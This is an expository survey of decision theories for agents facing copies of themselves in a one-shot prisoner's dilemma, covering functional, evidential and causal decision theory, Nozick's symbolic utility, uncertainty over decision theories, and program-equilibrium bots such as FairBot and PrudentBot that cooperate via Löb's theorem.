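| EDT | It learns that it has acted this way | Its beliefs about both policies and the other's act | Whatever its act is no evidence about | Cooperate |
| CDT | Its own act is different | Its payoff | Both policies and the other's act | Defect |
| CDT applied to policies | The policy on its own machine is different | Its own act and its payoff | The other's policy and act | Defect |
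| FDT | The shared code compiles differently everywhere | Both policies and both acts | Whatever does not depend on the policy | Cooperate |

Copies cooperate under FDT because the graph has an arrow from one agent's policy to the other's. The third row shows that choosing a policy instead of an act is not enough to make them cooperate.

FDT's formula also leaves out the agent's observations. MacDermott and colleagues call this being *updateless*, which means choosing the policy that looks best before taking into account what one has seen. In the termite case, being updateless would be enough on its own to make an evidential agent refuse, since it would compare an expected loss of $100,900 from paying with one of $100,000 from refusing. Being updateless makes no difference to what exact copies with identical inputs choose, because they see nothing that could tell them apart.

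The logical arrow is hard to justify from data. An agent can apply EDT by watching similar agents and recording how they fare, and CDT by assigning acts to such agents at random. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody knows how to discover logical arrows, even in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT and suggest no general method, so somebody has to supply the arrow, for instance by telling the agent that its opponent runs the same code.

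Other formal models also take the dependence as given. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses a function that maps the agent's policy to the policy of each party that depends on it. A party is in effect a copy if the function leaves the policy unchanged. Meulemans and colleagues use a probability distribution over the ways agents' policies might be related.

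MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT may be an adequate substitute for FDT. Updateless EDT needs only correlations and seems to disagree with FDT only in cases that philosophers consider poorly defined. But it still conditions on the agent's policy, so an agent that is certain of its policy can't use it to evaluate any other policy.

### Is it rational to cooperate with a twin?

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He counts cooperating with a twin among FDT's "insane recommendations", but concedes that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

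Schwarz accepts that selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT. To get the same benefit, he would instead build causal agents that care enough about others to cooperate. But such an agent gets 0 against a program that always defects, because it still cooperates. An FDT agent that recognises such a program will defect and get 1.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill suggests judging agents and acts separately, as causal decision theorists do in Newcomb's problem. Defecting can then be the right act even if the right sort of agent to be is one that cooperates. MacAskill's reasons for being that sort of agent include repeated games and other people's ability to tell what sort of agent one is. Those reasons don't apply when two existing copies play once in separate rooms, but FDT still recommends cooperating.

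MacAskill also offers a counterexample called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, which the agent can see and which would burn it to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb in the left box because it predicted that the agent would take the right one. FDT recommends taking the left box, because an agent whose function outputs "left" almost never finds a bomb there.

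In a reply to MacAskill, Abram Demski compares the unlucky agent to a gambler who makes a good bet at excellent odds and loses. MacAskill objects to ignoring what the agent can see. Even if he is right about Bomb, that objection doesn't apply to exact copies with identical inputs, because they have nothing relevant to ignore. MacDermott and colleagues describe a version of FDT that takes observations into account, and it still recommends cooperating with a twin.

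### Why must the agent be certain that it follows FDT?

Suppose FDT's output for the twin game is "cooperate". To evaluate defecting, an FDT agent must suppose that the same function outputs "defect" for the same input. That is mathematically impossible, just as 6288 + 1048 cannot equal anything but 7336. Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose something false but possible, such as "I am the kind of agent that defects here". In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent remains certain that it follows FDT even while it imagines FDT giving a different output.

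Impossible suppositions cause trouble because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT in fact outputs "cooperate", then supposing that it outputs "defect" implies both that the copy defects and that it cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. This reply is less help to an agent that has already proved what it will do than to one that doesn't yet know its output.

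*Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (Kocurek, 2024) separates two meanings of "my decision algorithm". It can mean one particular function or whichever function the agent runs. With the second meaning, an agent that imagines a different output is only imagining that it runs a different function, which is possible. Kocurek thinks this meaning suits most people, since they rarely know how they decide. Artificial agents that can read their own source code may be certain which function they run, and may then need to suppose the impossible, that this same function gives a different output. For them, Kocurek proposes treating the supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. This can keep the probabilities coherent, but it leaves open which changes of meaning are reasonable.

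The easier reading creates a problem for twins, because when an agent imagines that it runs a different program, its copy might still run the old one. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar variant of FDT and rejected it for this reason. The agent has to imagine both players running the same different program. That is possible, since a developer could have loaded a different program before making the copies, but the theory must still explain why this is the right alternative to imagine.

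### Is there a fact about which function a system computes?

MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two agents compute the same function, as FDT assumes. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. It might be computing the negative of each answer, or the minus sign might mean "positive" in that country, in which case the two calculators run the same algorithm. According to MacAskill, the choice between these descriptions is a matter of interpretation. If so, whether an agent has a twin also depends on interpretation, and so does what FDT recommends.

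A defender of FDT can say that, in the prisoner's dilemma, an act's effect on the payoffs determines whether it counts as cooperating, so nobody can relabel one agent's cooperation as defection. But agents can reach the same output by different procedures. An FDT agent and a program that always cooperates may both cooperate, yet the FDT agent should defect if it knows that the other program always cooperates.

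Demski replies that other theories also need there to be a fact about which computations a physical system runs. For example, if minds are computations, whether an animal is suffering depends on which computations are taking place in it. He agrees that a satisfactory account must not imply that every physical process runs many algorithms at once, and that such an account is difficult to find.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a possible account. On their view, a system implements an algorithm if there is a suitable translation from the system's states to the algorithm's states. The translation must still work when somebody interferes with the system. Changing something inside the system, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change first and then running the algorithm:

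τ(Run(system with change *i*)) = Run(algorithm with change ω(*i*))

Here τ translates states and ω translates changes. Geiger and colleagues show, for example, that a network of thirteen variables implements a small logic circuit with four inputs. This test is stricter than comparing outputs, because two systems with the same outputs may respond differently when someone changes their internal states.

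However, it is not strict enough by itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, they translated between language models with random weights and an algorithm for working out which person in a sentence receives something. The translations matched the models to the algorithm with 100 percent accuracy, even though untrained models can't do the task.

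Allowing only linear translations avoids this result, but evidence suggests that networks store some information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed. A defender of FDT could therefore prefer simple translations, but Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to weigh simplicity against accuracy.

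### Two fine-tuned versions of one model

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a particular use and changes some or all of its weights. If two fine-tuned versions of the same model answer even one prompt differently, they compute different functions overall, but they may still handle a prisoner's dilemma in the same way.

Whether two agents run the same decision procedure depends on how detailed a description one uses. Geiger and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training networks, has more specific versions, which still leave details such as the learning rate open. Two programs can therefore run the same algorithm at one level of description and different algorithms at another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit in a network is trivially an interpretation of itself.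 If FDT compared agents at this most detailed level, only exact copies would be twins. If it compared only inputs and outputs, a program that always cooperates would be the twin of any agent that cooperates in the same games.

FDT needs a level in between. A defender could look for the steps that determine the choice and test whether fine-tuning left them intact, for instance by moving internal states from one version to the other and checking whether the act changes as expected. If an agent concluded that the steps were intact with probability 0.7, *s* would be 0.7, and cooperating would beat defecting by 0.4. But this calculation assumes that "the same steps" has a definite meaning. That meaning depends on the level of description, and nobody has given a rule for choosing the level.

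### One model under two prompts

Two runs of one model share all their weights, but their prompts often differ. One may begin "You are Player A" and the other "You are Player B". In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the node includes the agent's observations, so different prompts give different nodes. Schwarz asks whether an agent imagining a different output for one problem should hold the function's outputs for other problems fixed. If so, changing Player A's output does not change Player B's, and FDT recommends defecting.

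Yudkowsky and Soares let an agent that supposes it will make a certain choice also suppose that it will choose the same way in similar decisions. In one of their examples, an agent that hates exercise goes to the gym today because it will face a similar choice next week. If there are no relevant differences between the two days, it should assume that it will choose the same way on both. They don't define a relevant difference, and for language models even a small change of wording might be one.

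They also mention, and prefer, a version of FDT that chooses a policy covering every possible input. Suppose the agent evaluates policies as if it were equally likely to be either player. Cooperating under both prompts is worth 2. Defecting as Player A and cooperating as Player B is worth 3 or 0, an average of 1.5. Defecting under both is worth 1. The agent should therefore cooperate under both prompts, however they are worded, as long as the game is the same.

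This works only if the agent ignores the information in its prompt about which player it is. An agent that took into account that it was Player A would prefer the policy where A defects and B cooperates, which gives A a payoff of 3. So when the prompts differ, cooperation can depend on the updatelessness that MacAskill criticizes with his Bomb thought experiment.

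## An agent that weights causal, evidential and symbolic utility

Causal, evidential and functional decision theory each apply a single standard to every choice. Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, proposed that a rational agent should combine several. These lectures became the opening chapters of his book *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). Under his rule, an agent chooses the act with the highest *decision value*:

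DV(act) = Wc × CEU(act) + We × EEU(act) + Ws × SU(act)

CEU is the act's causal expected utility, which CDT maximises, and EEU is its evidential expected utility, which EDT maximises. SU is the act's *symbolic utility*, the value it has because of what it stands for, apart from its results. Wc, We and Ws are the weights the agent gives to CEU, EEU and SU.

### Why combine the theories?

Nozick began with the amount of money in the transparent box, a detail of Newcomb's problem that he thought others had neglected. By the causal argument, someone who takes both boxes when the transparent one holds $1,000 should also take both when it holds $1, or even one cent, but few people would. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time and utility is proportional to money, EDT recommends leaving the transparent box behind whenever it holds less than $980,000, but few people would be comfortable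 leaving $900,000.

Nozick concluded that nobody has complete confidence in either argument. An agent that gives some weight to both will switch from taking one box to taking two as the amount in the transparent box, $X, increases. Taking only the opaque box has an evidential advantage of $980,000 − X and a causal disadvantage of X. With no symbolic utility, and with Wc and We summing to 1, the agent takes one box when X is below We × $980,000. If it weights the theories equally, it switches at $490,000.

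Under this formula, people who take both boxes at $1,000 but only one at $1 must give EDT a weight between about one in a million and one in a thousand. Oddly, the formula can therefore describe them only as almost entirely committed to CDT.

Switching also has simpler explanations. A one-boxer who takes both boxes rather than leave $900,000 may doubt that the predictor is as reliable as stated. At 90 percent reliability, even EDT recommends leaving the guaranteed sum only if it is less than $800,000. Someone who usually takes both boxes but leaves $1 may consider the amount too small to matter.

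*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) gives a pair of cases that avoid both explanations. In the first, the opaque box may hold a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Taking one box seems right, because only the gum is at stake for CDT. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds either a million doses and some gum or nothing. Taking both boxes now seems right, because only the gum is at stake for EDT. Yet in both cases EDT recommends one box and CDT recommends two. The paper also reports a study in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake for EDT than for CDT.

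### What an act can stand for

Nozick explains symbolic utility with the example of someone who resolves never to snack between meals. One snack then stands for all the others, and the person counts the harm of a lifetime of snacking against that one snack, even though eating it doesn't cause them to eat the rest. An act can also stand for something that isn't an act, such as being a certain kind of person.

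In CDT, an act's utility comes from what it causes. Nozick proposes that an act can also take on the utility of what it symbolises. One sign of this is that people keep doing something despite strong evidence that it doesn't have the effect they claim for it. For example, he suggests that some antidrug measures persist because they symbolise reducing drug use.

An act can have symbolic utility even if nobody else notices it. Barron (2001), in *Rationality, Evolution, and Symbolic Utility*, describes a scene from the film *Quest for Fire* in which a prehistoric hunter kicks dirt towards a valley where his band had bad luck. His enemies don't see it, and his companions, who feel the same way, learn nothing from it. Barron argues that the act's value comes from what it evokes in the hunter's own mind. Symbolic utility could therefore matter even in a one-shot game between players in separate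 rooms.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating may stand for being a cooperative person. But Nozick points out that to someone else, defecting may stand for being rational and unsentimental, in which case symbolic utility favours defecting.

### The condition for cooperating

Let *s* be the symbolic utility of cooperating minus that of defecting. With the payoffs used here, cooperating has a causal disadvantage of 1, whatever the other player is likely to do. Its evidential advantage is 2Δ − 1. Therefore:

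DV(cooperate) − DV(defect) = We(2Δ − 1) + Ws·*s* − Wc

The agent cooperates when We(2Δ − 1) + Ws·*s* is greater than Wc. Nozick does not work out this condition, but it follows from his formula.

The numbers in the next table are also invented for illustration and are not Nozick's. They are based on Wc = 0.4, We = 0.4, Ws = 0.2 and Δ = 0.9.

| Case | Causal term | Evidential term | Symbolic term | Total | Recommendation |
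|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 1 | −0.4 | +0.32 | +0.2 | +0.12 | Cooperate |
| *s* = 0 | −0.4 | +0.32 | 0 | −0.08 | Defect |
| *s* = 1, material payoffs ten times larger | −4 | +3.2 | +0.2 | −0.6 | Defect |

EDT alone would recommend cooperating in all three cases, and CDT alone would recommend defecting. The mixed agent cooperates in the first case only because of the symbolic utility of cooperating. As the stakes rise, the material terms grow while the symbolic term stays the same, so the agent switches to defecting once the payoffs are more than 2.5 times their original size.

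Without the symbolic term, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number would never change the agent's choice. With it, higher stakes can favour cooperating as well as defecting. If Wc were 0.2 and We were 0.6, the material terms would favour cooperating, and larger payoffs would increase that advantage.

### Does Nozick deny that cooperating is rational?

Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, says that Nozick "denies cooperation", citing his work from both 1969 and 1993. This fits the earlier work better. In 1969, Nozick suggested that when an act merely indicates a state without influencing it, evidential reasoning should not override dominance. By 1991, he thought that the answer depended on the payoffs, and gave two examples:

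| | Both cooperate | Agent alone cooperates | Agent alone defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 1,000 | 0 | 1,001 | 1 |
| Second game | 3 | −200 | 500 | Slightly less than 3 |

Nozick says we would think it rational to cooperate in the first game. He says it is rational to defect in the second if we have no special ties to the other player and no particular knowledge of what they will do. *Robert Nozick on Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Esmaeili and HajiAliAkbari (2021), also reports that he considers cooperating rational in some cases.

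Decision value gives the same answers even when the opponent is an exact copy. The calculations here ignore symbolic utility and assume that Wc and We add up to 1. In the first game, cooperating has an evidential advantage of 999 and a causal disadvantage of 1, so the agent cooperates if We is above 0.001. In the second game, if mutual defection has a payoff of 2, cooperating has an evidential advantage of only 1 and a causal disadvantage of at least 202. An agent that gave EDT 99 percent of the weight would still defect against its own copy. With the payoffs used in the rest of these examples, the agent would cooperate if We were above one half.

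Nozick also objects to a step in the argument for superrationality. Even if two players know they will choose alike, it doesn't follow that they can cross out the two unequal outcomes and compare only the other two. They may choose alike because each considers all four outcomes and concludes that defecting is better.

Esmaeili refers readers to earlier work by Saleh Afroogh for a different approach. In *A Contextualist Decision Theory*, Afroogh (2021) argues that the standards a decision must meet to count as rational rise with the stakes. It is rational for a local shopkeeper to expand the business on one marketing consultant's advice, but the owners of Google would need a committee of experts. A rough calculation may be enough for choosing between oranges but not for choosing a surgeon. The paper does not discuss Nozick or the prisoner's dilemma.

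On this view, raising the payoffs tenfold could require an agent to reason more carefully. But Afroogh insists that a rational act always maximises expected utility in a broad sense, and describes contextualism as a theory about how we use words such as "rational", rather than as a rival to existing decision theories. Contextualism therefore doesn't settle whether an agent should use causal or evidential probabilities when it meets a copy of itself. It also doesn't easily explain why people switch in Newcomb's problem when the transparent box holds $1 instead of $1,000, since the $1 million at stake is the same.

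### Where do the weights come from?

Nozick offers no theory that fixes the weights, though he says he would welcome one. He compares them to prior probabilities, which Bayesian theory also leaves open. The weights might vary with the type of decision, but if they can vary without limit, the rule is compatible with any choice. The rule makes predictions if the weights stay fixed, because an agent's choices in some games then limit which choices the rule allows in others.

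One way to choose weights is to consider which kinds of problems the agent will face. Nozick imagines pills that turn people into consistent followers of either CDT or EDT. If people will face many Newcomb problems with large prizes, CDT recommends the EDT pill, because taking it will cause better outcomes. EDT recommends the CDT pill if they will face many cases like the gene that causes both a disease and a taste for harmless food. A developer could similarly choose an agent's weights based on how often it will meet its copies.

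Giving EDT even a small weight can lead an agent to choose badly in the medical cases. Suppose the food has a utility of 1 for an agent, the disease has a utility of −1,000, and eating the food would raise the agent's estimate of the chance of disease by 10 percentage points. Declining then has an evidential advantage of 99 and a causal disadvantage of 1. An agent with We = 0.1 and Wc = 0.9 declines the food, even though this does nothing to prevent the disease, because the weighted evidential advantage (9.9) exceeds the weighted causal disadvantage (0.9). The tickle defence can avoid this result if the agent notices its taste for the food before choosing.

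Nozick once thought it absurd to give such evidence any weight. He later accepted that it should have some, and noted that people have acted on evidence of this kind. Calvinists, for example, looked for signs that God had chosen them, though they didn't think the signs could cause his choice.

### Do the three quantities share a scale?

Causal and evidential expected utility are both averages of the same payoffs, so they share a unit. But they overlap, because evidential expected utility includes the effects an act causes. The 1 that an agent gains by defecting therefore counts against cooperating in both terms. Nozick asks whether evidential expected utility should include only the part that isn't causal, but doesn't settle the question.

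Without the causal part, the evidential advantage of cooperating is 2Δ instead of 2Δ − 1. In the example with *s* = 0, the evidential term would rise from 0.32 to 0.72, and the agent would cooperate both with the original payoffs and with payoffs ten times larger.

Symbolic utility is harder to put on the same scale. Nozick proposes measuring all utilities in situations where acts have only causal connections to outcomes, then using those numbers in every other situation. To estimate *s*, we might therefore ask how much an agent would give up to bring about whatever cooperating stands for. But Nozick doesn't know how much of that value the act of cooperating inherits, and assumes only that it can't be more than the whole. Some acts also stand for impossible outcomes, and it isn't clear how to assign utilities to those.

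Watching an agent play many games would not let us separate Ws from *s*, because only their product affects its choices. A weight of 0.2 with *s* = 1 is equivalent to a weight of 0.1 with *s* = 2. The value of *s* also depends on the unit of utility. If we multiplied every utility by ten to change the unit, *s* would also become ten times larger and the agent would choose as before. The tenfold example is different because only the material payoffs increase.

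### Does symbolic utility belong inside ordinary utility?

Game theorists normally include everything an agent cares about in its payoffs, so they can object to a separate symbolic term. On their view, if an agent values cooperating for its own sake, the payoff table should already include that value as a bonus to both of the agent's payoffs for cooperating.

Nozick replies that what an act symbolises depends on the whole payoff table. Cooperating symbolises being a cooperative person partly because defecting would have had a higher payoff. If we add a large enough bonus for cooperating, it becomes the dominant act and no longer shows a willingness to forgo an advantage. He also argues that symbolic utility doesn't follow the expected utility formula. A one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal need not have a tenth of the symbolic value of reaching it, and may not symbolise the goal at all.

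This explains why one fixed bonus can't represent symbolic utility in every game, but within a single game, a bonus can replace the symbolic term. In the example with *s* = 1, we could drop the symbolic term and add 0.25 to both payoffs for cooperating. The causal disadvantage would fall to 0.75 and the evidential advantage would rise to 1.05. With both weights still at 0.4, the total would again be +0.12. Defecting would still dominate, so the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma. In general, adding Ws·*s*/(Wc + We) to both payoffs for cooperating gives the same choice. We therefore don't need to know whether an agent's symbolic utility is separate to predict what it does in one game.

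Treating *s* as one number is a simplification. Nozick suggests that cooperating with someone who cooperates has at least as much symbolic utility as cooperating with someone who defects, and that defecting against a cooperator has the least. The symbolic advantage of cooperating is then larger if the other player cooperates. An agent that doesn't know the other's choice would need to combine the two values, usually with an expected utility calculation, but Nozick thinks such a calculation may not apply.

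### Weights as credences

An agent might also give weight to both theories because it doesn't know which is correct. Its weights are then its *credences*, or degrees of belief, in the theories. In *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, MacAskill (2016) explores what follows if a decision theory should take such uncertainty into account. For each act, the agent multiplies the act's value according to each theory by its credence in that theory, then adds up the results.

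Let *p* be the agent's credence in EDT and 1 − *p* its credence in CDT. The agent cooperates when *p*(2Δ − 1) > 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* > 1/(2Δ). For exact copies, this threshold is 1/2. In that case FDT gives cooperating the same advantage as EDT, so an agent that also has some credence in FDT can add it to its credence in EDT.

Without the symbolic term, the arithmetic is the same as Nozick's, but he interprets the weights differently, as the "legitimate force" of each principle. He thinks neither principle is adequate alone. More evidence about decision theory might lead him to adjust the weights, but it would not show that either should have been zero.

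A thought experiment by MacAskill and colleagues illustrates the difference. Before deciding how to obtain doses of a cure, an agent can pay $5 for a book from the year 10,000 that reveals the correct decision theory. An agent that divides its credence between causal and evidential decision theory has reason to buy the book, because lives may depend on which theory is right, while an agent that is sure of either theory has none. On Nozick's view, the book could be useful only if it revealed the right weights.

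Symbolic utility also has no obvious place among the weights if they are credences, because it isn't a rival theory of rational choice. An agent that weights theories by credence would have to include it in its payoffs. In a footnote, Nozick raises a further problem for any mixed rule, which is that an agent may not be fully confident in the mixture either. He suggests adding any other principle the agent has some confidence in, with its own weight.

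### When there are many copies

MacAskill and colleagues argue that altruistic agents who are uncertain about decision theory should usually act as EDT recommends, even if they think CDT is more likely to be correct. In their main example, a transparent box holds one dose of a life-saving cure, and an opaque box holds ten doses if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box. CDT favours taking both boxes, which saves one more life, while EDT favours taking only the opaque box, which is evidence that ten people will live instead of one.

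Suppose that many similar agents face the same choice elsewhere. An agent that takes one box gets evidence that the others will do so too and save more lives. This raises the stakes for EDT but not for CDT, because the agent's choice has no effect on the others. If the predictor is perfect and the agents always choose alike, EDT favors taking one box by nine lives per agent. Twelve agents are then enough to make taking one box the better choice for someone with only 1 percent credence in EDT.

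The argument can apply to AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma if they care about more than their own payoffs. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of an agent, and each plays once against a copy that works for somebody else. Each of the company's agents tries to maximise the company's total payoff. An agent that cooperates causes the company to lose 1. But if all the copies are certain to choose alike, its cooperation is evidence that the company will get 200 instead of 100. It should cooperate if its credence in EDT is above 1/101, or about 1 percent. If it cared only about its own payoff, it would need a credence above one half.

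Such an agent's choice depends on how many copies it believes it has. Someone who persuaded it that it had a million could make it cooperate even if its credence in EDT were very small. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) considers the extreme case, in which agents cooperate on evidential grounds with others far away in the universe. It says that any credence in EDT above zero may give them a reason to do so. The paper's model assumes a finite number of agents, which is true of a company with 100 copies, but the paper notes that a universe big enough for such distant cooperation is most likely infinite.

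MacAskill argued in 2016 that taking decision-theoretic uncertainty into account gives new reasons to prefer CDT to EDT. This is consistent with the later argument, since an agent can be fairly confident that CDT is true and still act as EDT recommends because more is at stake if EDT is true.

### What the agent must know about itself

An agent needs to know only its payoffs to calculate the causal term in this game. In Nozick's second game it would also need a forecast of the other player's act, because cooperating causes an expected loss of between 202 and 497, depending on that forecast. The evidential term has the same requirements as EDT. The agent needs a belief about how the two choices are related, and it can't be certain of its own act, because the alternative would then have no decision value.

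An agent may instead know its inclination so well that Δ falls to zero, while still regarding both acts as possible. Cooperating then scores 1 lower than defecting in both the causal and evidential terms, so the agent cooperates only if Ws·*s* is greater than Wc + We. With the weights from the example, *s* would have to be above 4.

An agent must apply its weights but need not be able to report them. It also needs some idea of whether the other player's weights are similar, because two agents can both maximise decision value and still choose differently if one gives more weight to EDT. Nozick considers assuming only that each player's choice raises the probability that the other will choose the same, or, more strongly, that it makes a match more likely than not. With the payoffs used here, neither assumption is enough for EDT to favour cooperating, because a match would have to be more than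 75 percent likely after either act.

The symbolic term requires an agent to represent its act as standing for something it values, which neither CDT nor EDT requires. If a developer gives an agent a fixed reward for cooperating and the agent comes to value cooperating for its own sake, this is an ordinary utility attached to an act and needn't involve any symbol. A principle such as "never exploit a copy" is closer to Nozick's account if the agent treats one violation as standing for every violation. A violation may also be evidence that all the agent's copies will do the same, or cause developers to train the agent differently. Those connections are evidential and causal respectively, and the symbolic term covers only what remains after accounting for both.

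On Barron's account, the act must also evoke something in the agent, and it is unclear what would count as this in a machine. Nozick's account allows a behavioural test. A developer could keep the payoffs and Δ the same and change only what cooperating stands for, for instance by calling it loyalty in one game and sentimentality in another. If the agent's choices changed even though it understood that the descriptions affected neither the results nor what the other player would do, this would be some evidence of symbolic utility, though the agent might also be responding to the words out of habit.

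## Agents that can inspect each other: source code and difference signals

Agents that reason about their similarity have to guess how similar they are. Software agents can instead inspect each other directly before choosing. Each agent's choice can then depend on what it finds, so whoever chooses which agent plays also influences what the opponent does. This influence is causal, so causal decision theory takes it into account.

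### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games between programs that can read each other's source code. Two owners each submit a program, which receives the other program's code as input and then cooperates or defects. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither owner gains by submitting a different one, so it is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs rather than acts.

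Two programs that always defect still form a program equilibrium, but a cooperative equilibrium now exists too. Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The program can refer to its own code using a standard trick called quining. If both owners submit this program, each gets 2. If one owner switches to any other program, the other owner's program defects against it, and the owner who switched gets at most 1.

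This equilibrium breaks easily. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other, even though a comment doesn't affect how a program runs. The same happens if one owner writes the program in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program CliqueBot and compare a population of its variants to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". An owner could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones to include.

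### FairBot and Löb's theorem

CliqueBot checks how its opponent is written, but its owner cares about what the opponent does. Barasz and colleagues therefore study FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Its proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers.

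As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each seems to need a proof that the other cooperates before it can cooperate itself. Critch put a version of this question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them at first either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

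Two FairBots cooperate. The proof, which Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev, relies on Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. By this theorem, if PA proves □*p* → *p*, where □*p* means "PA has a proof of *p*", then PA proves *p*. This is surprising because □*p* → *p* means that if *p* has a proof, it is true, which seems harmless to assert about any statement. Yet PA can prove this only for statements that it can also prove outright.

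Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The argument then runs as follows:

1. From the code of the two programs, PA can prove that □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. Therefore PA proves that □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds the proof it was looking for, and cooperates.

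The argument here relies mainly on Löb's theorem, which has a short proof. The proof uses a self-referring sentence, ψ, which is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then *p*". If ψ has a proof, PA can prove that it does by checking the proof. Combining the two proofs gives a proof of *p*, and the theorem's premise (□*p* → *p*) then gives *p* itself. So if ψ has a proof, then *p*. This statement is equivalent to ψ, so we have proved ψ. Because ψ now has a proof, *p* follows.

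This argument does not use the payoffs. FairBots cooperate with each other because cooperation is the act that requires a proof and defection is the default. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also examines the mirror image of FairBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. By the same reasoning, two of these programs defect against each other, even though they look more trusting than two FairBots.

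Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets its mirror image. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must choose opposite acts. Since no opponent can exploit FairBot, it defects and its mirror image cooperates.

FairBot is much less fragile than CliqueBot. Two FairBots can cooperate even if their owners wrote them in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs in different formal systems. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn its owner 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against a program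 that always defects.

The next table shows what the owner of the program on the left gets against each opponent.

| Own program | Always cooperates | Always defects | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

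### Limits on the length of proofs

FairBot as described could search forever, so nobody could run it. Critch analysed a version that considers only proofs of at most *k* characters and defects if it finds none. He proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which implies that two such programs cooperate when *k* is large enough. The programs can rely on a general argument about what the searches will find, without retracing them. For large *k*, the length of that argument grows only about as fast as the number of digits in *k*, so it eventually fits within the limit.

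Critch's result also covers pairs of programs with different code and different limits on proof length, provided that each program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Each limit must also allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

Duclaux and colleagues have since checked bounded cooperation by computer, in about 159,000 lines of the proof language Lean, most of them written by language models. They proved theorems about what each pair of programs does instead of running the programs, because the searches are finite but far too long to be practical. It is still unknown how large *k* must be. Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem in *Math for AI safety* and says that a good upper bound would show how large a *k* is enough, whereas the current argument shows only that some *k* is.

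PrudentBot is harder to adapt to a limit on proof length. To cooperate with FairBot, it must prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, which means proving that FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation fails. PA can't prove this, because it would have to prove its own consistency. The original PrudentBot therefore uses a stronger system for this step, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. When proofs have a length limit, showing that a search fails can take a longer proof than the search itself allows.

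Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a contrary program that searches for a proof, at most *k* characters long, that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. It can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate, which would make the proof's conclusion false. So it defects. If a proof of at most *k* characters could always show that a search had failed, there would be a short proof that this program defects, and its search would have found it. Proving that a search has failed must therefore sometimes take more than *k* characters. How many more is an open question, and the outcomes of several matchups that Duclaux and colleagues studied depend on the answer.

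### Why a causal reasoner would submit such a program

In the ordinary game, defecting is better whatever the opponent does, but when owners choose programs that can read each other, no program is best against every opponent program. An owner who follows CDT treats the opponent's program as fixed, but not its act, because the opponent reads the owner's program before acting. Against FairBot, for example, a program that always defects earns 1, while another FairBot earns 2.

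PrudentBot does at least as well as always defecting against every program in the table, and better against FairBot and other PrudentBots. CliqueBot does better than PrudentBot only against an exact copy of itself. So an owner who doesn't know which of these five programs the opponent will submit should choose PrudentBot, unless the opponent is more likely to submit the same CliqueBot than to submit either FairBot or PrudentBot.

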